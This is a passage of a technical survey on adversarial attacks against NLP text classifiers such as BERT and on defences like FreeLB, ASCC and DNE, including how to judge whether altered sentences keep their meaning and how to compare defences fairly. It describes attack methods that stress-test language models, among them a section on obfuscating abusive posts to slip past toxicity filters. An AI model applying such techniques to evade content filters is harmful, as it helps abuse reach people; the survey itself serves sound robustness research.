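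PGD needs no synonym list or sentence encoder, but each step takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, while ordinary training takes one of each per batch. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) uses every step's passes to train the model as well as to find the shift. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the shift can also compute the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. PGD uses the parameter gradient only at the final shift, whereas FreeLB averages the parameter gradients from all $K$ steps and then updates the model once. The model therefore learns from a series of shifts of increasing strength, as if the batch were $K$ times larger. With three steps, training still takes about three times as many passes as ordinary training.

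Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to improve performance on ordinary text. FreeLB raised BERT's test score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. The team measured robustness only to shifts in the embeddings. On CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are acceptable English, they used 2,000 PGD steps to search for the worst small shift. The median rise in loss was 0.0006 for an ordinary RoBERTa model, 0.0128 for one trained with PGD and 0.0001 for one trained with FreeLB. PGD training, which uses only the final shift, apparently made the model easier to disturb than ordinary training did.

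A model that resists every shift in the ball will resist every synonym replacement only if the ball contains those replacements, and nothing guarantees that it does. Zhu and colleagues describe such shifts as strictly stronger than changes to real text, because they can reach points that no word occupies, but this holds only under the same condition. Suppose every synonym's vector lies at a distance of 1 from the original word's. Replacing four words is then a shift of size 2, because the squared distances add up, so a ball of radius 2 covers up to four replacements but not five. A larger ball would cover more, but it would also include many more points that mean nothing or lie near words of the opposite meaning, and the model would have to give all of them the original label.

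The search may not reach the edge of the ball. Zhu and Rao used a radius of 1 for FreeLB, but their search started from a shift of about 0.02 and took ten steps of length 0.01, so it could get no further than about 0.12. They also cite a benchmark in which removing the limit on the shift and taking more steps made models more robust.

Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, object that FreeLB treats a text as one block of numbers, although the same word occurs in many texts and some words matter more than others. They made two changes. TAVAT stores the latest shift for every token in the vocabulary and uses it as the starting point the next time that token appears, where FreeLB starts at random. It also scales each token's shift $\eta^i$ by

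$$n^i = \frac{\lVert \eta^i \rVert}{\max_j \lVert \eta^j \rVert}$$

TAVAT gives each token a scaling factor, which is the size of its shift divided by the largest shift. If three tokens have shifts of size 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the factors are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so tokens that strongly influence the loss can move further than the rest. On RTE, a GLUE task with only a few thousand training examples, BERT's test accuracy was 66.4% with ordinary training, 70.1% with FreeLB and 71.0% with TAVAT.

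TAVAT was much less effective against an actual word-substitution attack. Li and Qiu report that TextFooler reduced accuracy on IMDB to 13.6% for BERT and 15.8% for the TAVAT model. The same table gives clean accuracies of 90.9% and 98.9%, though elsewhere they give 95.7% for TAVAT. Calculated from those in the table, the attack's success rate fell only from 85% to 84%. TextFooler did need to change more of the words (17.3% instead of 6.1%) and make more queries (2,093 instead of 1,134). The BERT figures are identical to those that Jin and colleagues published, so the comparison is probably between models from different training runs.

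### Staying among the synonyms

A ball around a word ignores where its synonyms are. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, restrict the search to the convex hull of the synonyms' vectors, the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents. For two words it is the line between them, and for three it is a triangle. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the vectors:

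$$\hat{v} = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Here $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the vectors of the word and its synonyms. The method, called ASCC, searches for the weights on these vectors that most change the model's prediction. It computes the weights with a softmax, whose outputs are always positive and add up to one, so the search can follow the gradient without a projection. The model then trains to classify the original text correctly and to give nearly the same probabilities for the altered text.

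An average of "dull", "boring" and "drab" is still not a word. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty from the search's objective, based on the entropy of the weights:

$$H(w) = -\sum_j w_j \log w_j$$

An entropy penalty on the word weights pushes the search towards real words without forcing it to choose one. Equal weights on three words have an entropy of 1.10, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, and putting all the weight on one word brings it to zero. In a test on IMDB, a moderate penalty raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%, and clean accuracy from 80.6% to 82.2%. This is good evidence that searching over blends of words wastes some of the training.

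Dong and colleagues compared ASCC with training on other regions. One was the smallest box around the synonyms with sides parallel to the axes, which other researchers use because it makes proofs of robustness easier. The box contains much more empty space than the hull. A triangle fills at most half of its box, and a few dozen synonyms in a space of 300 dimensions have a hull with no volume at all. For an LSTM on IMDB, accuracy under attack was:

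| What the training searched | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Ball | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Box | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Real words chosen with HotFlip's gradient method | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 79.0% | 77.1% |

The ranking fits the idea that a region should follow the synonyms closely, and the method that used real words came second. But the methods also differ in other ways, such as the loss they minimise, so the shape of the region may not explain the whole gap. On SNLI, ASCC beat the box method by only one to five points.

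ASCC also improves the word vectors. Each altered vector is a mixture of synonyms' vectors, so a training update adjusts all of them at once. When Dong and colleagues trained an LSTM normally with the resulting vectors, its accuracy under attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an undefended model. Much of the defence therefore seems to come from the vectors.

ASCC needs several search steps per batch, as PGD does, and apparently loses some clean accuracy. Jin and colleagues' ordinary LSTM and convolutional network reached about 90% on IMDB, compared with 82% for ASCC, though the two groups trained their models differently.

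*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) uses the same kind of hull. During training, its method (DNE) replaces each word's vector with a random point in the hull, using weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of positive numbers that add up to one. Like other adversarial training, it also searches for the worst combinations. To classify a text, DNE runs the trained model on several randomly shifted copies and combines the answers, so each prediction takes several times as much computation. The randomness also makes the scores noisy, which could mislead an attack that ranks words by small differences in score, so part of any measured gain may come from the noise.

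DNE assumes that every point in the hull keeps the meaning of the original word, which is doubtful for a word with several senses. The hull of "poor" may contain both "bad" and "broke", and a point halfway between them has no clear meaning in a restaurant review. Both methods also depend on their synonym lists. If a list leaves out a word that an attacker uses, the training never covers it, and if it includes a false synonym, the model learns to ignore a real difference in meaning. Models such as BERT pose a practical problem as well, because they split some words into several pieces. A word and its synonym may then have different numbers of vectors, and there is no obvious way to average them.

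### When longer training makes a model less robust

Adversarial training can also go on for too long. Zhu and Rao trained BERT for 100 passes over SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, with FreeLB, TAVAT and a third embedding method, InfoBERT. The loss on the shifted training sentences fell almost to zero within a few passes. On sentences held out of training, the loss under a ten-step PGD attack rose as training went on. This is robust overfitting, in which the model keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training data but worse at resisting attacks on other data.

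Zhu and Rao blame memorisation. When they attacked the training sentences again from new random starting points, the FreeLB and TAVAT models still classified nearly all of them correctly, but accuracy began to fall when the attack was given more than the ten steps used in training. The models had adapted both to the training sentences and to the strength of the attack they were trained against.

A rising loss doesn't always mean more errors. If the probability a model gives the correct class drops from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but the prediction was wrong in both cases. Some of the increase may come from the model growing more confident in mistakes it already made. A developer should track adversarial accuracy on held-out text along with the loss.

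The usual remedies for overfitting did little. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, stopped the rise in loss only at rates of 70% or more, and accuracy under attack was then poor. Weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, didn't stop it at all. Zhu and Rao had more success with flooding, which changes the loss $J_0$ to

$$J = |J_0 - b| + b$$

Training is unchanged unless the loss falls below the level $b$, where the gradient changes sign and training pushes the loss back up. If $b$ is 0.1, a loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16, so fitting the training data more closely no longer lowers the training objective. With this change, the held-out loss under PGD stayed low and accuracy under PGD improved.

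Against TextFooler, the benefit was less consistent. The table shows adversarial accuracy without and with flooding.

| Training method | BERT on SST-2 | DeBERTa on AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.0% | 12.6% |
| FreeLB | 8.9% → 11.9% | 26.0% → 26.6% |
| TAVAT | 14.6% → 11.2% | 25.6% → 21.1% |
| InfoBERT | 6.3% → 6.8% | 27.5% → 29.5% |

(The first row covers only training without flooding.) Flooding made the TAVAT models less robust to TextFooler on both datasets, even though it made them more robust to PGD, which shifts embeddings instead of changing words. A developer who uses PGD to pick a training method or decide when to stop may therefore choose the wrong model for real text. It is safer to save the model after each pass through the training data, run a word attack on held-out texts, keep the version that does best, and use a separate set of texts for the final test.

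## Checking that the altered sentences still mean the same

A word attack uses real words, but the original label may no longer be correct for the altered sentence. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows a film review in which TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, so TextFooler recorded a success. But many readers would also call the new sentence negative, in which case BERT was right.

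Altered sentences whose meaning has changed can distort both the training and the test. If both use the same attack, a model can raise its score without getting better at handling synonyms. It can learn to give these sentences their original labels, or get used to the rare words the attack tends to insert.

### Synonyms in the wrong sense

Many replacements are synonyms of the original word only in a sense that doesn't fit the sentence. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, use the review "I highly recommend it" as an example. In WordNet, "recommend" can mean to express a good opinion, with "commend" as a synonym, or to push for something, with "urge" and "advocate" as synonyms. Only "commend" fits the review. PWWS takes synonyms from every sense, so it may try "I highly urge it".

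Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 texts in which PWWS had replaced 26,600 words to fool a BERT news classifier. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the original word as used in the text, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of it. About 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", which usually break the grammar. PWWS replaced more than six words per text on average, so few texts are likely to contain only synonyms that match the original sense.

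Attacks that don't use WordNet start from even poorer lists. Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in news items and collected 30 candidates for each word from three sources. The average list contained:

| Source of candidates | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
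| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

TextFooler's embeddings therefore offer about one right-sense synonym for every four or five words it tries to replace.

These counts probably make the attacks look somewhat worse than they are. A program chose the sense of each word, and such programs make mistakes. WordNet's synonym lists also leave out near-synonyms that a reader might accept. Chiang and Lee argue that a word outside those lists is unlikely to preserve the meaning, but they didn't ask people to rate the words in the last column.

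### Why automatic filters miss bad replacements

A poor list of candidates would do little harm if the attack's filters removed the bad ones. TextFooler's word-vector filter catches antonyms because the makers of the embeddings pushed antonyms apart. It is much worse at distinguishing between senses of a word, because each word has a single vector for all its senses. "Urge" is therefore as close to "recommend" in a film review as it is in travel advice.

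Chiang and Lee measured how well this similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is roughly chance. It scored 0.98 against antonyms, 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms and 0.43 against other forms of the same word. The last score means that "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than a right-sense synonym is, so a stricter threshold favours ungrammatical replacements over good ones.

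Comparing whole sentences doesn't reliably show whether the meaning has changed. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a news item with random common words, the Universal Sentence Encoder gave a similarity of roughly 0.80 or more. Many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms gave scores about as high as replacing them with synonyms. The original and altered texts share most of their words, and developers rarely train sentence encoders to detect how changing a single word affects the meaning.

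Grammar checkers also miss errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which the checker LanguageTool found no mistakes and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per item.

Similarity scores carry some information: Hauser and colleagues found that people were much more likely to accept a replacement when its word or sentence similarity was high. But an attack tries many candidates and keeps those that both pass the filter and fool the classifier, so it tends to find the filter's mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) demonstrates this weakness by attacking the encoders that measure similarity, swapping words for antonyms while keeping the score high. Jin and colleagues acknowledge such failures in TextFooler, which replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the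 other".

### What human raters found

Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether word replacements made by four attacks preserved the meaning of the text. They showed 100 replacements per attack, each inside a short passage with the changed word highlighted. Five people rated each replacement from 1 (strongly disagree that the meaning was preserved) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.47 for TextFooler, 2.70 for PWWS, 2.55 for BERT-Attack and 1.85 for BAE. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 3% of BAE's scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

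To get from single words to whole texts, Hauser and colleagues counted a text as valid only if every replacement in it was acceptable:

$$P(\text{valid text}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of successful texts with $i$ replaced words, and $q$ is the share of replacements that raters accept. With $q = 0.24$, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two has 5.8%, and one with three has 1.4%. Weighting these chances by $p(i)$ and adding them up gave about 4% valid texts for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, so 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve the meaning.

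That estimate assumes that whether one replacement in a text is acceptable is independent of the others. Hauser and colleagues think it overstates the share of valid texts, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. But it could also understate that share if the acceptable replacements cluster in the same texts. In the extreme case, where each text's replacements are either all good or all bad, about 24% of TextFooler's texts would be valid.

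Jin and colleagues' own evaluation of TextFooler was far more favourable. Two native English speakers judged 100 altered film-review sentences and 100 altered sentence pairs from the entailment dataset SNLI. The labels they gave to the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time for the reviews and 85% for SNLI. They also rated each altered sentence as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (half a point) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. Grammar scores were only slightly lower for the altered sentences than for the originals (4.01 versus 4.22 out of 5 on the reviews).

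Much of the disagreement comes from the questions the studies asked. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two texts "similar" because only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning, so they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) also asked this in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, a survey of 378 people about nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. The table converts each study's average for TextFooler to a scale from 0 to 1, but the comparison is rough because the answer options differed.

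| Study | What raters judged | Average | From 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues (film reviews) | Similarity of the sentences | 0.91 out of 1 | 0.91 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether the changes preserve the meaning | 3.28 on a 1–5 scale | 0.57 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the altered text preserves the meaning | 2.47 on a 1–4 scale | 0.49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one highlighted change preserves the meaning | 3.47 on a 1–7 scale | 0.41 |

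The three studies that tested whether meaning was preserved roughly agree. Dyrmishi and colleagues' results also support Jin and colleagues' on labels. Their participants gave the correct label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts and 88.8% of unaltered texts, not a statistically significant difference. A reader can often tell that a review is negative even after TextFooler has garbled some of its details. Most of TextFooler's successes on reviews therefore seem to reveal classification errors, although many of the altered sentences no longer mean the same as the originals.

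Participants were less accurate at labelling texts altered by other attacks: they labelled 74.8% correctly for PWWS, 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 55.4% for BAE, where guessing would give 50%. Across all nine attacks, they gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the dataset's. They also did this for 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

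Whether heavier changes look worse also depends on whether one checks the label or the meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the share of words changed and whether people gave the right label, but heavier changes preserved less of the meaning. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, counted an example as valid only if it kept both. Of the synonym-based examples, 44% were valid when the attack changed 5% of the words, and 14% when it changed half of them. Each figure comes from 50 examples and three raters. They propose giving lighter attacks more weight in the final score, with the lightest level tested counting for half and each heavier level for less.

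### How stricter rules change the result

Morris and colleagues sort the rules for altered text into four kinds, which they illustrate with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks a rule about meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks a rule about grammar. A third rule, on overlap, limits how many characters can change. The fourth excludes text that looks suspicious, such as "Am I gonna compare thee", because a reader would notice the tampering.

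They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 between words and 0.98 between sentences, thresholds they chose from human ratings, and rejects any change in which LanguageTool finds a new error. The average rating for preserving meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18 out of 5 on the MR film reviews, where 4 means "agree". The attack's success rate against BERT fell sharply on all five datasets:

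| Dataset | TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

A weak search doesn't seem to explain the drop. Under the same strict rules on MR, a genetic search used more than 100 times as many queries and succeeded only 12.0% of the time. The word-similarity threshold mattered most, since the stricter attack's success rate on MR went back up to 52.9% without it, compared with 28.7% without the sentence threshold and 11.6% without the grammar check.

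The low success rates still don't prove that BERT is robust to synonyms. Hauser and colleagues point out that the strict attack's high thresholds also exclude many replacements that people accept, and any of those might fool the model. The original TextFooler has the opposite problem, since it tests many changes that a reader would reject.

### What models learn from invalid text

Morris and colleagues also compared the two attacks as sources of training data. From the 9,595 training sentences in MR, TextFooler made 7,382 adversarial examples and the stricter version made 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data lowered clean accuracy, while adding the stricter version's raised it slightly. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust on average over five training runs, so the gain Jin and colleagues reported on the same dataset may not be reliable.

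Hauser and colleagues tested whether a model needs adversarial examples. During training, their program picked important words in each text and replaced them with random neighbours from TextFooler's embedding space, favouring the less similar ones. It did not check whether a replacement fooled the model. The table gives TextFooler's success rate after each kind of training.

| Training | AG News | Yelp | Training time on AG News |
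|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 90.5% | 19 minutes |
| With random neighbours | 52.4% | 29.8% | 5.5 hours |
| With TextFooler examples made once | 56.2% | 95.1% | 45 hours |
| With new adversarial examples throughout | 34.5% | 59.5% | 160 hours |

Training on random replacements worked better than training on TextFooler's own examples on both datasets. This suggests that much of the usual gain comes from adapting to the kind of text the attack produces, which a model can do without training on the attack's worst cases. On AG News, making new adversarial examples throughout training still worked best. On Yelp, that method did worse than random replacement, but the researchers had stopped its training early to save computation.

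They also added a step after training that makes eight copies of each text, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each copy (not counting very common words such as "the"), and adds up the logits. Together with the random training, this cut the success rates of TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack to below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. But the researchers ran the attacks on the classifier alone, then checked how many of the successful texts still worked after the extra step. An attack that searched against the whole system might do better. An added word-similarity rule had also already made PWWS and BERT-Attack much weaker.

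### Whether attackers need to go unnoticed

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) reject the requirement that changes be hard to notice. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, they argue that someone posting abuse wants to get past the filter and still convey the insult, and doesn't care whether the text looks odd. Such a person might write "foo lish" for "foolish" or add "peace" at the end of the message.

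Their attack, ROCKET, applies simple tricks of this kind and uses only the classifier's decision. On a dataset of abusive tweets, it succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries per text. TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, succeeded 10.4% of the time with 78 queries when run without the probabilities it normally uses. Human raters scored how well the toxic message survived, with 2 as the maximum, and gave ROCKET 1.98 and TextFooler 0.87.

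Dyrmishi and colleagues take the opposite view for text that has to persuade a person. A phishing email with strange wording may pass the filter but still fail because it makes the recipient suspicious. Participants in their study thought a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, so the two groups disagree mostly about which attackers matter.

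Both sides require the altered text to keep its harmful meaning. Whether it must also look natural depends on who will read it, so a developer defending a spam filter should decide this before testing. Chen and colleagues make an exception for adversarial training, where they consider small, high-quality changes important. A test of whether training made a model robust to synonyms must use real synonyms, regardless of what real attackers do.

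### Using language models as raters

Rating texts by hand is slow, so several recent projects use a large language model instead. *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses such models to evaluate and improve adversarial examples. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025), a language model checks altered reasoning questions during the attack. Human annotators then reviewed 50 questions from each of three datasets and found that the meaning had survived in 98%, 94% and 88% of them. With only 50 questions, the 88% could plausibly be between 76% and 94%. The annotators judged whether the meaning differed "substantially", which lets smaller changes pass.

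A language model may approve a pair of texts just because they look almost identical. To guard against this, *perturber* (2026) also measures how many characters changed. Its judge, Llama-3.3-70B, rated 313 pairs three times each. A large character change shows that the pair was not trivial, but the judge's verdict may still be wrong. Three ratings from one model are also less independent than ratings from three people, especially at a temperature of zero, where the model gives nearly the same answer each time.

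*Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how sensitive language models are to question wording, uses a narrower definition. A change is acceptable if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to find it. Both people and a language model checked the four riskiest kinds of change, such as typos and deleted common words. This definition suits accuracy scores, which depend only on whether the answer is right.

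Some recent work on adversarial training still relies on similarity alone. *destroR* (2025), which trains classifiers for Bangla text, filters altered sentences with a sentence encoder. The paper acknowledges that the encoder can overrate the similarity of very short texts and that human raters still need to confirm the results.

### Rating a sample and correcting the score

A developer can estimate the share of invalid examples from a modest sample:

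1. Draw at least 200 successful adversarial examples at random for each model, trained and untrained. If half are invalid, 200 examples give a margin of error of about 7 points, 100 give 10 and 400 give 5.
2. Mix in unaltered texts to show how often people disagree with the dataset's labels anyway.
3. Show each text alone and ask for its label, with "can't tell" as an option. Then show the original beside it, highlight the changes and ask whether they preserve the meaning. Ask whether the text looks altered only if the attacker has to fool a reader.
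4. Use at least three raters per text, don't tell them which model it came from, and take the majority answer.
5. Include pairs with obvious answers. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers accepted "bad" as a replacement for "good", until the researchers added a note explaining the task.

A language model can then rate the remaining examples, provided its answers agree with the human ones on this sample.

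If $C$ is clean accuracy, $A$ is adversarial accuracy and $r$ is the share of successful examples that are invalid, the corrected adversarial accuracy is

$$A' = A + r\,(C - A)$$

The attack made the model misclassify a share $C - A$ of the test inputs that it had classified correctly, and the correction adds back the fraction $r$ of these successes that are invalid. For BERT on film reviews, Jin and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of 86.0% and an adversarial accuracy of 11.5%. If 8% of the successes are invalid, in line with the 92% agreement on labels, the corrected accuracy is 11.5 + 0.08 × 74.5 = 17.5%. If 96% are invalid, as Hauser and colleagues found on other datasets with a much stricter standard, it is 83.0%. A corrected score therefore means little unless the developer also reports which standard the raters applied.

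The correction can change the gain from training as well. In this invented example, the attack has to change more words to fool the trained model, so more of its successes are invalid:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Measured adversarial accuracy | 20% | 40% |
| Invalid share of successes | 30% | 50% |
| Corrected adversarial accuracy | 41% | 64.5% |

The gain rises from 20 points to 23.5. If the invalid share were 30% for both models, the trained model's corrected score would be 54.7% and the gain would shrink to 13.7 points. With 200 rated examples per model, the ratings alone add nearly 6 points of uncertainty to the gain, so neither change would be conclusive.

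The corrected score is still an upper bound, because it counts every attack that ended in an invalid sentence as failed, even though a valid adversarial example may exist for the same text. The developer can look for one by banning the rejected replacements and rerunning the attack on those texts.

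## Setting the attack's limits and comparing defences fairly

Even if every altered sentence keeps its meaning, adversarial accuracy depends on the limits the tester sets on the attack. A developer can raise a model's score without retraining it, for example by limiting the attack to fewer queries. Scores for two defences are comparable only if both were tested with the same attack under the same limits.

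### Settings that move the score

The table shows how each setting usually changes the measured score of the same model or, in the last row, of models trained in the same way.

| Setting | Change | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words the attack may change | Larger | Falls |
| Candidate replacements per word | More | Falls |
| Required similarity to the original | Higher | Rises |
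| Queries per text | More | Falls |
| Length of the test texts | Longer | Usually falls |
| Choice of test texts | Only those the model got right before the attack | Rises |
| Source of the altered texts | An attack on another model | Usually rises |
| Random seed used in training | Different | Rises or falls |

The choice of candidate replacement words alone can turn a weak attack into a strong one. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) attacked a BERT classifier for Yelp reviews with a greedy search that, like TextFooler, ranks words by the effect of deleting them. They changed only the source of replacements and the filters. The attack succeeded on 33.7% of reviews with synonym embeddings, 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet.

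Loose rules about how an attack may change a text can also make its search method look better than it is. TextFooler had appeared stronger than the genetic attack, but when Morris and colleagues ran both searches under TextFooler's rules on the MR movie-review dataset, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's search 91.1%. The genetic search needed 3,226 queries per text, while TextFooler's needed 77.

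A query limit favours some attacks over others. Yoo and Morris's team found that searches which rank the words once do well on small budgets, but searches which reconsider every word after each replacement do better on larger ones. Particle swarm optimisation, the population-based search used in the PSO attack, succeeded on 47.2% of Yelp reviews with synonym embeddings, but took 20,279 queries on average, compared with 189 for the deletion-ranked search. A tester who stops every attack after a few hundred queries will miss many of the errors that only a longer search finds.

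The choice of test texts also affects the reported accuracy. *S-GBT* (2026), which proposes a defence with provable guarantees, reports accuracy on 1,000 texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so the figure leaves out the model's ordinary errors. Measured this way, the DeBERTa classifier with an adversarial accuracy of 17.82% would score 20.0%.

The largest distortion comes from testing one model on texts that were altered to fool another. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used TextFooler to attack a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews, which cut its accuracy to 3.5%. They then gave the same altered reviews to two more BERT models, trained on the same data with new random seeds and no defence, and both scored over 76%. When the researchers attacked each new model directly, accuracy fell to 1.6% and 2.5%. Some papers didn't make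 clear which kind of test was used, so the researchers had to email the papers' authors.

### One test for eleven defences

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, set out to compare defences under the same attack limits. Earlier papers had used different synonym sources, query budgets and limits on changed words, and most had tested a defence against very few attacks. Some defences also assumed that the defender knew the attacker's synonyms.

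Li and Xu's team required a sentence similarity of at least 0.84. They allowed at most 50 candidate replacements per word because adding more barely lowered BERT's accuracy. An attack could change up to 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in an IMDB review. The query limit was 50 times the number of words, or about 2,200 for an average news item of 44 words. They left out the genetic and PSO attacks, which were slow and did poorly within this limit, so the results cover only greedy attacks.

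All the models started from BERT, and each attack used 1,000 random test texts. The table gives clean and adversarial accuracy in percent and is ordered by the result for TextFooler on AG News.

| Defence | AG News: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
| Adding adversarial examples | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
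| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
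| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |

SAFER and RanMASK classify many randomly altered copies of each text and combine the answers. SAFER swaps in synonyms, while RanMASK hides words. Si and Zhang's team proposed MixADA, which adds adversarial examples and also trains on blends of two texts and their labels. In their test of BERT on IMDB, one version of MixADA scored 17.4% under TextFooler, while adding adversarial examples alone scored 3.1%. Under the common limits, both methods scored 19.0%.

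FreeLB++, Li and Xu's variant of FreeLB, removes the limit on the size of the embedding shift and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Without that limit, the number of steps sets the size of the search region for a given step length. Li and Xu suggest that a larger region prepares the model for stronger attacks. But with too many steps, the shifted text no longer resembles the original, and both clean and adversarial accuracy fall.

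On AG News under TextFooler, FreeLB++ beat RanMASK, the previous best published defence, by 13.6 points. It beat the next defence in the table, adding adversarial examples to the training data, by 12.9 points. Under BERT-Attack on the same dataset, FreeLB++ came seventh of eleven. On IMDB it ranked first under both attacks, though it beat SAFER by only 1.4 points under BERT-Attack.

The ranking also depends on how well each defence was tuned, so equal limits on the attack don't make a comparison fair if only one defence has good settings. Li and Xu's team took the other defences' settings from the original papers, and some of those settings were poor for this purpose. When the team raised the size limit used by PGD and FreeLB from 0.01 to 1, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% to 45.2% for PGD and from 30.5% to 45.8% for FreeLB. Much of the advantage of FreeLB++ therefore comes from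 searching further, which helps PGD as well.

### What the defence knows and what it reveals

A defence that trains on the attacker's synonym list can practise on the very replacements it will face. To prevent this, Li and Xu's team built the defenders' lists from one set of word embeddings and the attackers' from another. They then repeated the AG News test with a shared list:

| Defence | TextFooler, separate lists | TextFooler, shared list |
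|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% |

Using the same synonym list for attack and defence added between 11 and 16 points. Real attackers can use any words they like, so the researchers recommend reporting results with separate lists. Even those results may slightly overstate robustness, because the two lists overlap. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers', and for these words the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

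A defence can also score higher by giving the attack less information. SAFER can combine its predictions on altered copies of the input by averaging their logits or by reporting each class's share of the votes. On AG News, voting raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%. The copies tend to agree, so the vote shares stay close to 0 or 1 and give TextFooler little to guide its search. Li and Xu's team recommend averaging the logits when comparing defences, because the higher score from voting may only mean that this kind of attack can't find the errors.

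### Seen and unseen attacks

As with A2T, a model trained on one attack's examples usually does best against that attack. Raina and colleagues call an attack unseen if its examples were not used in the adversarial training. They added DeepWordBug's misspelled texts to a DeBERTa model's training data and tested the model against four attacks. The table shows adversarial accuracy on film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes, the same dataset as MR) and on tweets labelled by emotion, before and after this training.

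| Attack | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (seen) | 20.1% → 37.4% | 8.3% → 29.5% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% → 22.4% | 5.8% → 4.7% |
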